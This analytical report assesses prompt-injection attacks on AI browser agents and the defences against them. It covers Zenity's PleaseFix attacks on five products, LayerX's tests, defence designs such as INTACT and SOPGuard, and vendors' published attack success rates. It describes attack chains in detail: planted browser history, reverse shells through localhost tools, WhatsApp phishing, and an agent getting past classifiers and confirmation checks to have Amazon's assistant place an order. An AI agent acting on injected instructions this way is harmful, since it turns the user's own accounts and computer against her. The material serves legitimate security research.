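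SOPGuard's weak point is its second step. Code compares the labels, but the model decides which data went into a result, so enforcement depends partly on the model's judgment. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the labels agreed closely with those assigned by people (a score of at least 0.955, where 1 is perfect), even with ten sites. A smaller model did worse. Automated attacks designed to mislead the labelling raised the violation rate slightly. Trail of Bits points to a research system called CaMeL that relies less on the model. In CaMeL, one model plans from the user's request alone, another reads untrusted content but has no tools, and ordinary code tracks where data came from and who may receive it.

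SOPGuard may also miss data that leaves through a web address the agent opens, as happened in Trail of Bits' example. Wang and colleagues describe checks on tools that type text into a page, but they don't discuss the addresses an agent opens.

### When the origin is the wrong test

People often want an agent to move data between sites. Wang and colleagues mention a user who asks the agent to send her shipping address from a shop to a friend on Discord. SOPGuard therefore asks for approval instead of blocking the transfer. But a user who has already requested the transfer then has to confirm her own request. Frequent prompts of this kind will produce the approval fatigue that Vardanyan and Zenity Labs warn about.

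*SPIDES* (2026), an October paper on controlling how information flows through browser agents, argues that the same-origin policy should not be the main rule for them, because some transfers between sites are safe and some within one site are not. In one of its test attacks, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into her public profile. The email and the profile are on the same site, so their labels would match and SOPGuard would allow the transfer.

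Trail of Bits found the same problem in its own tests. Its researchers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or pieces of the user's messages. One way to extract this data was through Instagram's own chat. The extended same-origin rule would permit that, because the agent may still send requests to Instagram when only Instagram is on the list. A defence against such attacks has to consider who prompted the transfer and who can see the result, neither of which can be determined from the site's address.

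Origins can also mislead about who wrote something, because whatever an outside company's script adds to a page takes on the site's own origin. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, another October paper, Iqbal (2026) measured this on the front pages of 1,270 websites. Browsers' usual method attributed 10% of a page's elements (headings, links, buttons and so on) to outside parties. When Iqbal tracked which script had created or changed each element, the figure rose to 22.7%.

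This affects the protection in Chrome. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can read a shop's product listings but not the banner ads. The protection works if the ad is in a frame from another site. Iqbal points out that if a script writes the ad directly into the shop's page, the check treats it as the shop's own content.

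Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, relies on web semantics, meaning what each element is and what browsers let it do. A link can open a page, for example, but a heading can't. INTACT records who created each element and then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of the steps chosen so far. The model can propose an action only on that element, and ordinary code checks that the element permits the action. If an outside party created or changed the element, the user has to approve the action.

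Suppose an attacker plants a heading that instructs the agent to click "Buy now". The instruction may influence the model, but at that moment the model can act only on the heading, which does nothing when clicked. When the model later receives the "Buy now" button as input, that input no longer includes the heading's text.

Iqbal tested this on copies of 1,091 real pages, each with one planted attack. He instructed the model to obey any injected text, so the results measure how well the design contains a misled model, not how easily attackers can mislead one. A conventional planner that read the whole page included the attacker's action in 73.1% of cases. With INTACT the figure was 12.8%, and each of those actions would at most have produced a request for the user's approval. Most involved a field or button that the attacker had added, such as a "Continue" button that looked like the next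 step of a form, which a hurried user might well approve.

The table compares the three designs.

| | Trail of Bits' rule | SOPGuard | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Every origin in the conversation | The origins behind each piece of data | Who created or changed each element, and what the element can do |
| Part left to a model | None | Deciding which data went into a result | Choosing a step for each element |
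| When it involves the user | Never; it blocks the request | When data would move to another origin | When the agent would act on an outside party's element |
| Measured cost | Not tested | 2% to 6% more time | Planning took 83 seconds instead of 2.5 |
| Main gap | Prevents ordinary work across sites | Misses harmful transfers within one site | Covers one page at a time |

INTACT would seldom interrupt users. For 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, its plan needed no approval, and about half of the remaining tasks involved only a cookie or consent notice. Its main drawback is speed, since it makes a median of 55 model calls per task. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce planning time to 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

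He also reports that isolation reduced functionality on only 3.7% of tasks. That figure is probably too low. It counts tasks where an AI judge approved the conventional plan but not INTACT's, and the judge often couldn't decide. The same model made the plans and judged them, and nobody carried them out. It rated 10% of INTACT's plans as inappropriate, compared with 5% of the conventional ones.

INTACT and SOPGuard largely address different problems. INTACT limits what hostile text on a page can make the agent do there, while SOPGuard monitors data the agent has carried from an earlier page. Iqbal excludes attacks that span several pages, including most of those on Comet and Claude in Chrome. He also trusts whatever a site's own servers deliver. A stranger's comment on Reddit would therefore not need the approval required for third-party content, although the model would still see it separately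 from everything else.

*ceLLMate* (2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends. A website publishes a map of what each kind of request does, such as sending a message or changing a setting, and software blocks requests that the user's task doesn't need. This could distinguish an edit to a public profile from an ordinary visit to the same site, which an origin label can't do. It also works with any agent, but somebody has to write an accurate map for every site, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner object to placing that burden on web developers. Iqbal designed INTACT to work without websites' help because sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures.

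None of these designs has yet been tested on the full range of tasks people give agents. Iqbal's tasks all ended in an action on the page, and he left out requests for a summary. INTACT's planner can't compare values in different elements, so it couldn't pick the cheapest of several flights. A summary needs even more of the page at once, and most of the attacks on Comet began with a request for one.

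## Zenity's comparison of five browser agents

At Black Hat on 5 August 2026, Zenity presented PleaseFix, a set of attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The attack chain against Claude and the thefts of local files and passwords through Comet are part of the same research. The new material covered Atlas, services running on the user's computer, and the browser history that agents consult.

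One team attacked all five products, so its results show how much the harm depends on what each agent can do. They are less useful for ranking the products, because the team used different attacks on different products and published no success rates.

### Whether PleaseFix is new

The name PleaseFix comes from ClickFix, a trick that criminals use on people. A web page shows a visitor a fake error, with instructions to fix it by pasting a command into their computer, which then runs whatever the attacker wrote. Zenity describes PleaseFix as an attack in which an agent takes the visitor's place and follows instructions planted in content it reads for an ordinary task.

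Both tricks rely on persuasion and on authority the victim already has, so the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the software. But a person has to paste the command herself, which gives her a chance to become suspicious, while someone using an agent may never see the instructions.

Zenity introduced the name PleaseFix on 3 March 2026 for a family of vulnerabilities in Comet and other agentic browsers. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reported that the firm also called the problem an "agent trust failure". By August, Zenity was presenting PleaseFix as a new class of vulnerability.

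That claim is hard to support. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) attributes both original attacks on Comet to indirect prompt injection. Zenity defines PleaseFix as applying wherever an agent treats untrusted content as something to execute, which is close to a definition of indirect prompt injection. Trail of Bits had also described agentic browsers reviving old web attacks two months before the name appeared. Bargury seems undecided, since in his conference summary he calls the agents' powers "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and then announces a new vulnerability class.

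PleaseFix is better understood as a name for indirect prompt injection against agents with powerful tools. The research is still valuable because it shows how much an attacker can do with those tools. The most novel part is the planted browser history, which can contain a false fact about the user instead of an instruction.

### The capability that set the limit

*Pwning Agentic Browsers with PleaseFix* (Cohen and Bargury, 2026) names the browser protection that each product weakened. The table combines that list with the results Zenity reports.

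| Product | Capability that set the limit of harm | Most serious results reported |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Acting on any site where the user is logged in | Phishing messages to her WhatsApp contacts, an Amazon order on her card, access to a private code repository |
| Claude in Chrome | Running scripts on any open page | Theft of Gmail messages, sharing of her Google Drive, takeover of her Slack, X and Claude accounts |
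| Comet | Opening local files and services on her computer | Takeover of her 1Password account, control of the computer |
| Gemini in Chrome | Opening services on her computer | Control of the computer, deletion of cloud servers |
| Copilot in Edge | Opening services on her computer | Corruption of a database, theft of her browsing history |

Cohen and Bargury list Atlas as breaking the same-origin policy, but all five agents could act across sites. Claude went from Gmail to Google Drive, for example, and Comet went from a calendar to a password manager. Atlas stands out because OpenAI had kept it away from local files and services. An attacker who misled it could harm the user's online accounts but, as far as Zenity reports, not her computer.

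An agent's capabilities limit what an attacker can do, but the results also depend on which accounts and programs the researchers gave their test victim. For example, Gemini deleted the cloud servers through a website where the user was logged in, and Atlas might have been able to do the same.

### From a browser tab to the whole computer

A computer uses the name "localhost" to refer to itself. When a developer runs a database console or an unfinished website on her laptop, she opens it in her browser at a localhost address, and the traffic never leaves the machine. She may leave the tool without a password, or stay logged in to it, because she assumes that only someone using her computer can reach it. Zenity calls localhost a machine's most trusted zone.

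Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, which keeps a page's code away from the rest of the computer. Some local tools are meant to run code outside it. A Jupyter notebook, for instance, is a web page where a user types code, which a program on the user's computer then runs with access to their files. The same-origin policy normally stops a script on another site from reading or operating the notebook, but an agent can open the notebook in a tab, type code and run it, as the user would. The sandbox is still working as designed, because the browser has only sent text to a program that the user installed.

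In Zenity's tests, Gemini used a Jupyter notebook to open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker type commands on it. Comet opened one through Open WebUI, a chat interface for AI models, and Ollama, which runs such models on the user's machine. Edge's agent reached pgAdmin, a database management program, and corrupted an entire database.

The attack works only if the victim is running a suitable tool at the time. Most people never run one, but developers and data scientists often do, and their computers are likely to hold source code and keys to company systems. An attacker who sends calendar invitations to a software firm's engineers has a reasonable chance of reaching someone who is running such a tool.

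Comet opened localhost pages freely. Google and Microsoft had tried to stop their agents from doing so, but Zenity says its researchers quickly got around both blocks. Zenity doesn't say whether either block was a rule in code or a model's judgement. Blocking localhost completely would inconvenience developers, who test new websites there and may want an agent's help.

SC Media reports that, in a demonstration, a calendar invitation let the researchers take over a computer through Comet in about five seconds. It attributes the takeover to Comet's access to local files, which Perplexity has since blocked. But Zenity says in its own summary that the attacker gained full control through the local AI programs, so blocking file access may not have fixed this more serious attack.

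There is less evidence for the localhost attacks than for those on Claude and Atlas. By mid-October 2026, Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, the firm's list of publications, included technical accounts of the Claude and Atlas attacks and Spanish slides from a later talk, but no separate account of the localhost or browser-history findings.

### Planted browser history

An agent that can read the browser history can find a page the user saw last week or guess which of two products she prefers. It treats the history as a record of what she did. Zenity found that a website could use a 16-year-old browser feature to add false entries to the history, and that agents treated these entries as genuine. The firm calls this HistoryFixing.

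SC Media reports that a malicious site could make it look as if the user had visited extreme pornography sites or researched an embarrassing illness. She might never notice, since few people read their browsing history. If she asked the agent to summarise her interests, the summary would include the false visits. False entries could also lead the agent to recommend the attacker's product or send her to a phishing page.

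Zenity also reports worse results. Planted history led Gemini to delete live servers in the victim's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies. Edge's agent leaked the user's entire browsing history. Atlas added the attacker to a private repository on GitHub, where programmers store source code, and so gave him lasting access. SC Media reports instead that Atlas made private repositories public, which would expose the code to everyone. Zenity doesn't explain in its summary how the planted history led to these actions or what the user had asked for in each case.

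The attack needs one click, by the user or the agent, so it is zero-click only if the agent clicks. According to Zenity, the false entries remain until the user clears her history by hand. Most of the other attacks depend on the agent reading hostile content during the current task, but this one could harm the user weeks or months after she visited the site, with no suspicious page open at the time. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had suggested a similar delayed attack, in which a fake bank site leaves a false phone number in an agent's memory.

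The delay makes detection harder. A filter that looks for injected instructions could pass a list of plausible page titles, because the titles contain no instructions. A check on the agent's actions might be more useful, but it could also fail if it used the false history to infer what the user wanted.

Berschadski (2026) reports in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome now labels pages the agent opened in the background as agent actions. The labels help users see what the agent did, but they wouldn't expose false history entries planted by a page that users opened themselves. To guard against those, the browser would have to record whether each entry came from a real visit or from a website's code, and withhold the second kind from the agent. Users can reduce the risk now by clearing their history, or by turning off the agent's access to it where the product allows this.

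### Two attacks on Atlas

Both main attacks on Atlas begin with a comment under a post on X. In Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, the user asks Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. The attacker's comment sends the agent to a website that looks connected to the newsletter, where further instructions present the attacker's task as part of signing up. Zenity had already used this technique, intent collision, against Comet.

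In the first attack, Atlas opened WhatsApp in the browser, read the victim's contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact. The messages came from her real account, so her contacts had more reason to trust them than a stranger's email. The attacker didn't have to choose a victim in advance, because he could leave the comment under a popular post and wait for someone to use an agent there.

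Atlas had four defences against the attack. One classifier checked whether a page looked malicious, and it rejected a simple hostile page that had misled Comet. A second classifier looked for injected instructions. A third check stopped the agent when it tried to open WhatsApp, and a line in the system prompt told Atlas to ask the user before sending a message. The researchers got past all four, mostly by changing how they presented the task. Atlas marked the work in red as sensitive throughout but still sent the messages.

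When the agent stopped on WhatsApp without a message or explanation, the researchers first took the check for a fixed block. They later returned to the problem and found that Atlas could act on WhatsApp in other circumstances. They concluded that the check depended on whether the user really wanted to act there. An outside tester with less time might have recorded it as a fixed block.

The second attack started the same way and led Atlas to Amazon. The agent put an item in the victim's cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it would not press the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to press the button, but every attempt failed.

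Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus placed the order on the victim's card. Nobody had attacked Rufus itself. It received a request from the customer's logged-in account and could not tell that a misled agent had written it. In computer security, both agents would be called confused deputies, because each was misled into misusing its legitimate access.

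The only firm limit should not have been at the final button, because Atlas had already changed the address by then and a shop can offer several ways to complete an order. Asking the user to confirm when the agent enters a new delivery address might have exposed the fraud earlier. Amazon could also require customers to approve Rufus orders in a way that an agent in the browser can't complete, such as through a prompt on their phone.

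Zenity Labs reported that Rufus wrongly described an order for a tablet as an order for an Xbox. SC Media reported instead that Atlas ordered something cheap and then persuaded Rufus to swap it for an Xbox. Zenity Labs' account is more likely to be right, since its researchers ran the test.

### Google's design for checking an agent

In December 2025, before it let Gemini in Chrome type into pages, Google published a plan for containing a misled agent. Suppose a user asks Gemini to accept a meeting, and the invitation contains hidden instructions to open her company's cloud account and delete its servers. In the design Parker describes, the attack has to pass several checks.

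1. A classifier scans the invitation for injected instructions while the planning model works. If it finds an attack, Chrome blocks actions based on that content.
2. If the planning model proposes opening the cloud account, a separate check decides whether that site is relevant to accepting a meeting. This check hasn't read the invitation, so the hidden text can't influence it directly.
3. If the site is on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, ordinary code makes Chrome ask the user first.
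4. Before each action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic compares the action with the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action and can veto it. The planning model then tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.
5. Before a purchase, a message or another action with serious consequences, the agent tries to pause for permission or asks the user to take the last step herself.

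Chrome asks the user before it signs in to a site with Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the saved passwords. This is safer than the setup Zenity exploited in Comet, where the agent could open the password manager's website and read a login.

The design combines hard boundaries with models' judgements. Code can enforce the list of permitted sites, for example, but a model decides which sites go on it, and that model can make mistakes even though it hasn't read the attacker's text. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planning model, and a dangerous click may look harmless in a short description. The last check is the least certain, since Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a consequential action.

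A broad request also weakens the checks. If the user asks Gemini to tidy up her cloud account, that account is relevant, and deleting a server might fit the goal. This could explain how planted history led Gemini to delete servers, but Zenity hasn't described the request. Whatever the request, false history is a difficult case for the design because it comes from the browser, not the page the agent is reading. Parker says Google also checks the agent's use of sources other than web pages, but doesn't mention history.

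The day before Zenity's talk, Berschadski wrote that Chrome prevents a compromised agent from acting arbitrarily on unrelated sites where the user is logged in. He didn't mention Zenity's findings. His statement could be true of the patched browser, or it may describe Google's intended design. He didn't say whether Chrome has moved beyond the simpler version of site checking that Google started with.

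### Which agent did best

SC Media reports that Gemini in Chrome was the only agent that fared well in the talk. The researchers couldn't make it tamper with local files, and they got it to open a malicious address only with difficulty. In its technical account, however, Zenity Labs calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it has tested.

The two descriptions may concern different things. Atlas had the more restrictive design, since it refused all access to local files and localhost, while Google responded better to the reports. Judged by the worst harm Zenity achieved, Gemini did not do well, because the researchers used it to take control of a computer and delete cloud servers. A reverse shell normally lets an attacker read and change the user's files, so Gemini's refusal to access them directly would have done little to protect a user who had a notebook open.

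The agent that was hardest to mislead may also not be the one that did the least damage. Zenity gives some indication of effort, such as the days spent on Amazon's purchase button, but doesn't report the number of attempts for any product. Comet looks weakest on the available evidence, because a simple page misled it and nothing stopped its agent from reaching localhost.

### What the developers replied

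Zenity told all five developers before the talk. The table gives the replies and fixes that are public.

| Developer | Reply | State of the flaws when Zenity gave its talk |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Paid the researchers $1,000 | All reported flaws patched, according to SC Media |
| Perplexity | Accepted the report on local files | Local files blocked, with later bypasses; no fix announced for localhost |
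| OpenAI | Acknowledged the risk on 17 February 2026 | No patch |
| Anthropic | Closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible | No patch, according to SecurityWeek |
| Microsoft | Not made public | Unknown |

According to SC Media, the other developers told Zenity that they already knew about some flaws, could not reproduce others, or saw no need for a fix. SC Media doesn't specify which company gave which answer. CTech also reported that the behaviour was described as intended, but it is unclear which of them said so. Anthropic probably already knew about the flaw in the second Claude report, since it closed that report as a duplicate, but most of the other answers could have come from any of the four developers.

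Google's record is the best of the five, though the claim that it patched every flaw comes from coverage of the talk. Zenity's overview says only that it reported the localhost flaws to Google, and describes planted history as a problem for any agent that can read the history, so it's unclear whether the claim covers the history attack. The $1,000 payment is small compared with the $20,000 maximum Google offers for breaches of its agent's security boundaries. Google may have thought the flaws less serious than Zenity did, or judged that they fell outside the boundaries covered by the larger rewards.

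Zenity reported the WhatsApp and Amazon attacks on 11 January, and OpenAI replied about five weeks later. It acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was actively working on resistance to such attacks. This was consistent with its public position, as Nolan (2025) had reported in December that OpenAI expected some attack methods against AI browsers to persist.

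Zenity Labs is too generous in largely excusing the lack of a patch. It argues that the attacks exploit what an agentic browser is designed to do and that there is no single faulty line to correct. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will never be misled, but OpenAI could have blocked the agent from taking certain steps, for instance by requiring a confirmation outside the agent's control before any message went to a whole contact list. Perplexity's block on local files, though incomplete, shows that a developer can reduce the harm without first solving prompt injection.

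### Hard boundaries against soft guardrails

Zenity Labs concludes that soft guardrails are "labels, not access controls", and that developers need limits in code. SC Media quotes Bargury as calling soft guardrails mostly useless because a smart model will find a way around them. The tests only partly support this view.

| Boundary | What enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas: two classifiers and the sensitive-site check | Automated judgement | Stopped early attempts, then failed |
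| Atlas: asking before sending a message | A line in the system prompt | Failed |
| Atlas: final purchase button | Code, according to Zenity | Held, but Rufus placed the order |
| Atlas: no local files or localhost | Part of the product's design | No bypass reported |
| Comet: block on local files | Code | Bypassed twice |
| Gemini and Edge: block on localhost | Not stated | Bypassed |

Every boundary that Zenity identified as soft eventually failed. At least one hard boundary also failed, and the attacker got his Amazon order despite another. "Hard" describes how a limit works, and a hard limit can still cover the wrong thing. Perplexity's rule covered only certain forms of a file's address, and OpenAI's covered only a button, so attackers had other ways to reach the file and make the purchase.

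The better argument for hard boundaries is that their failures are easier to fix. An attacker gets past a soft guardrail by presenting the same action more persuasively, so a developer who blocks one wording still faces all the others. Getting past a hard boundary requires finding an action or address that the rule omitted, and a developer can close that gap and test the result. OpenAI's exclusion of local files and localhost was the most successful limit in Zenity's tests, perhaps because it removed a whole capability instead of filtering its use.

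Zenity's researchers had no access to Atlas's server-side code, so they inferred which boundaries were hard from the agent's behaviour. They called the purchase limit a hard boundary after failing to bypass it for a couple of days, but the WhatsApp check had also seemed impossible to bypass at first. If testers call a boundary hard because it held, the result can't show that hard boundaries hold. Comet's block is a better test because Perplexity had described it as a rule in code, and it failed twice.

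Calling soft guardrails "mostly useless" also understates their value. Atlas's classifiers forced skilled researchers to build a convincing website and revise it repeatedly, while Comet had followed the instructions on a crude page. A criminal who wants to catch many people with little effort might give up and choose an easier target. That benefit could shrink quickly once an effective method becomes public or attackers have software that revises the text for them. A soft guardrail isn't reliable enough to protect a user's savings, but removing it would make attacks easier.

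Bargury's conference summary is more balanced than the slogan. He credits some developers with making the researchers' work difficult through fixed filters and human review, but he says the researchers found ways around those too.

### The retirement of Atlas

OpenAI was already closing Atlas when Zenity gave its talk. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced on 9 July 2026 that the browser would stop working on 9 August, four days after the talk. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reported the launch on 21 October 2025, and OpenAI's own launch post says the browser became available worldwide on macOS that day. Atlas therefore lasted less than ten months, not the "20 months" SC Media reported.

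In its notice, OpenAI gives a commercial reason for retiring the browser. It is moving the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, and it mentions security only to warn that a discontinued browser may stop receiving updates. SC Media called the browser "vulnerability-plagued", which might suggest that security problems ended it. Security may have played a part in private, but OpenAI has not said so in anything it has published. SC Media also called the retirement quiet, although OpenAI's James Sun announced it on 9 July in a post quoted by Android Authority.

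Atlas's retirement removes the product Zenity attacked, but OpenAI still offers this kind of agent. It directs users to a ChatGPT desktop app, whose built-in browser supports multiple tabs and account logins, and to a Chrome extension. It also offers a cloud browser, which could keep an agent away from the user's computer and everyday logins. The desktop app and the extension may not have the limits that protected Atlas users, such as the block on localhost, and Zenity hasn't published tests of the WhatsApp or Amazon attack on either.

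## How far the findings can be relied on

Zenity published no success rates for its attacks on the five agents, and most of the other demonstrations lack them too. Researchers showed that a hostile page, email or invitation could make an agent do something harmful, but how much that proves depends on the defences that were supposed to stop the attack.

If a developer says that code keeps the agent away from local files, one opened file disproves the claim, however many attempts it took. This makes Zenity's bypass of Perplexity's file block a strong finding. But if the model's judgement was the only defence, a single success adds little, because developers already admit that attackers can mislead models. Readers then need to know how often the attack works, along with the number of attempts, the model and its version, the settings (above all the approval mode) and the time the researchers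 spent on the attack text. Small details can decide the result. One attack on Comet stopped working after Trail of Bits' auditors corrected mistakes in its wording.

### Six products out of six

In June 2026 LayerX published a test of Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and three smaller agentic browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. In the attack, which LayerX calls BioShocking, a hostile page gets the agent to play a game where the usual rules don't apply, then presents a theft as one of the moves. All six agents went to a GitHub repository where the user was logged in, copied login details from it and gave them to the attacker. LayerX had put the details there in a harmless file for the test.

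LayerX reports six successes on six products, but not how many attempts it made, which models the products were using or which approval settings were on, so the result doesn't establish a success rate of 100%. If its researcher finished the page first and then tried it once on each product, the result would be strong evidence of a serious weakness. Assuming the six products were equally easy to mislead, a true success rate below about 60% would produce six successes in a row less than one time in twenty. But if he revised the page for days until every agent had been misled at least once, the same result would be compatible with a success rate of 1%.

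The results were also old by the time LayerX published them. It had reported the attack to Perplexity on 20 October 2025 and to OpenAI and the three smaller developers on 30 October, nine days after Atlas launched. It reported the attack to Anthropic on 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released at least two new Opus models between then and June.

LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, the three smaller developers never replied, and Anthropic's patch failed. It doesn't explain whether the original page still worked against Claude after the patch or whether its researcher had to change the page. A failure against a changed page would be much less surprising. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) and *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) both relay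 LayerX's account, and neither adds the number of attempts. Mascellino's publication had contacted the developers, but his article contains no replies.

BioShocking also needs more help from the victim than most of the attacks on Comet did. The victim has to open the hostile page and ask the agent to play the game, whereas people routinely ask agents for summaries.

The test showed that, at least once in each product, no hard boundary stopped the agent from going from a stranger's page to a private repository. That supports LayerX's first recommendation, that the agent should ask the user before it reads data from a logged-in account, regardless of how often the attack works. LayerX also recommends that agents detect when a page tells them that normal rules no longer apply. This would be another soft guardrail, because it would rely on the model to detect the attempt.

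### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tested each new model, contain the most detailed published measurements for a browser agent. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, covers 129 test environments that Anthropic kept out of the model's training. Each contains an attack by professional red-teamers. Anthropic chose environments where the model always sees the attack, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded.

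Each model faced ten attempts per environment, or 1,290 in all. Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork, first without safeguards and then with auto mode, which combines the injection detectors with the classifier that can block the agent's actions. These results are with extended thinking switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments breached, auto mode |
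|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, the attack success rate varied more than thirtyfold between models from one company. Changing a single setting could also affect the rate considerably. With extended thinking off, it fell to 17.8% for Opus 4.8 but rose slightly to 4.30% for Opus 5. A proof of concept that doesn't name the model could therefore describe a product against which one attack in three succeeds, or one in a hundred.

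Cowork never runs without safeguards, because the detectors stay on even when auto mode is off. Anthropic's browser test did not cover Cowork with the detectors on and auto mode off, which falls between the two configurations it tested. People who choose "Skip all approvals" use this untested setup, and they have the least protection.

The zero success rates for attacks attracted the most attention. The Decoder's title, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes too far. In Anthropic's own tests in August, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with both defences running. It is also unclear how hard the red-teamers tried to beat auto mode specifically. Anthropic describes the evaluation as adaptive, meaning that attackers refine their attempts, but every model in the table faced the same number of environments, and VentureBeat lists a browser test with 129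 environments for Opus 4.8 in May. The red-teamers may therefore have written their attacks before auto mode was in place. If so, the results show only that auto mode stops attacks that weren't designed to get past it.

Anthropic's older figures are another reason for caution. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker given 100 attempts per environment succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. In tests it published in August 2026, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same model with what appear to be the same safeguards. The most likely explanation is that the second set of attacks was better.

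The newest model is Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant. But the card adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a secondary source, identifies these as instructions in text that users paste in themselves. If so, a user who copies a suspicious email into the side panel to ask about it may be taking a bigger risk than one who lets the agent read it in the inbox.

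### What other developers publish

Nobody can make the same comparison for Atlas or Gemini in Chrome from their developers' safety documents. In VentureBeat's comparison from spring 2026, none of OpenAI, Google and Meta had published a browser test. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score from one injection test, which used known attacks on connectors. Meta had results on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks. Google had published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models, although Parker says it measures them.

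The closest thing to a shared measurement is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on more than one model. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in that series. The chances against the other two GPT-5.6 models were 30.4% and 43.9%.

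These figures come from Anthropic, and they aren't a ranking of browser agents, because the scenarios also cover coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison could be unfair to Claude in this respect. However, the attacks are a fixed set, and Anthropic warns in the same card against relying on fixed sets.

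Independent failure rates for complete products are rarer. Wang and colleagues' SOPBench found leaks in roughly two-thirds of its runs on Comet and Atlas, but it tested one kind of attack on invented data. Depending on the test, the reported failure rate for browser agents can be zero or about two-thirds.

### What a small rate means over many attempts

A low success rate can still add up to a large risk over many exposures. If each exposure to an attack has a chance *p* of success, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

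An exposure here means that the agent reads a page containing an attack. Most pages contain none, so one person might take years to meet 100 attacks, if ever. A company with thousands of employees would reach that number much sooner. An attacker who sends 100 people hostile invitations, each with a 1% chance of working, will probably get into at least one account, and sending them costs almost nothing.

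The formula can also be used to estimate how high the success rate could be when every attempt fails. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, they can't exclude a true success rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a 1% rate would produce that result about one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

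For the 1,290 failed attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode, this gives an upper limit of about 0.23%. That is a good result, but at that rate an agent that met 100 attacks would still have about a one in five chance of falling for at least one. The limit may be too low, because ten attempts in the same environment are largely the same test repeated. If only the 129 environments count as separate trials, the upper limit rises to about 2.3%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones the red-teamers wrote.

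### When attempts affect one another

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for one, ten and 100 attempts. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
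|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula does fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100, probably because some situations are easy for the attacker and others almost impossible. Once the attacker has succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts achieve little. An earlier VentureBeat article shows the same pattern for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative figure would have passed 78% after eight attempts.

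Opus 5's browser results are even more uneven. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded. If each of the ten attempts in every environment had independently had that chance of success, about 40 of the 129 environments would have been breached at least once. Only 11 were, and in those 11 the attacks must have succeeded more than 40% of the time on average.

The formula overstates the risk over many exposures for a user who encounters attacks at random. But an attacker can try many versions of a text, keep one of the few that work almost half the time, and send it to everybody. The people who receive it then face a much higher risk than the average of 3.70%.

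An attacker who learns from failure breaks the assumption in the other direction, since each attempt makes the next more likely to succeed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, up to 64 revisions raised the success rate from 0.49–4.00% to 31–95%. With those starting rates and 64 independent attempts, the formula gives about 27–93%, so the overall rise is close to what independent attempts alone would produce. Resending the same failed text hardly counts as an independent attempt, but revising it can give the attacker a chance of success as good as an independent attempt would, or better.

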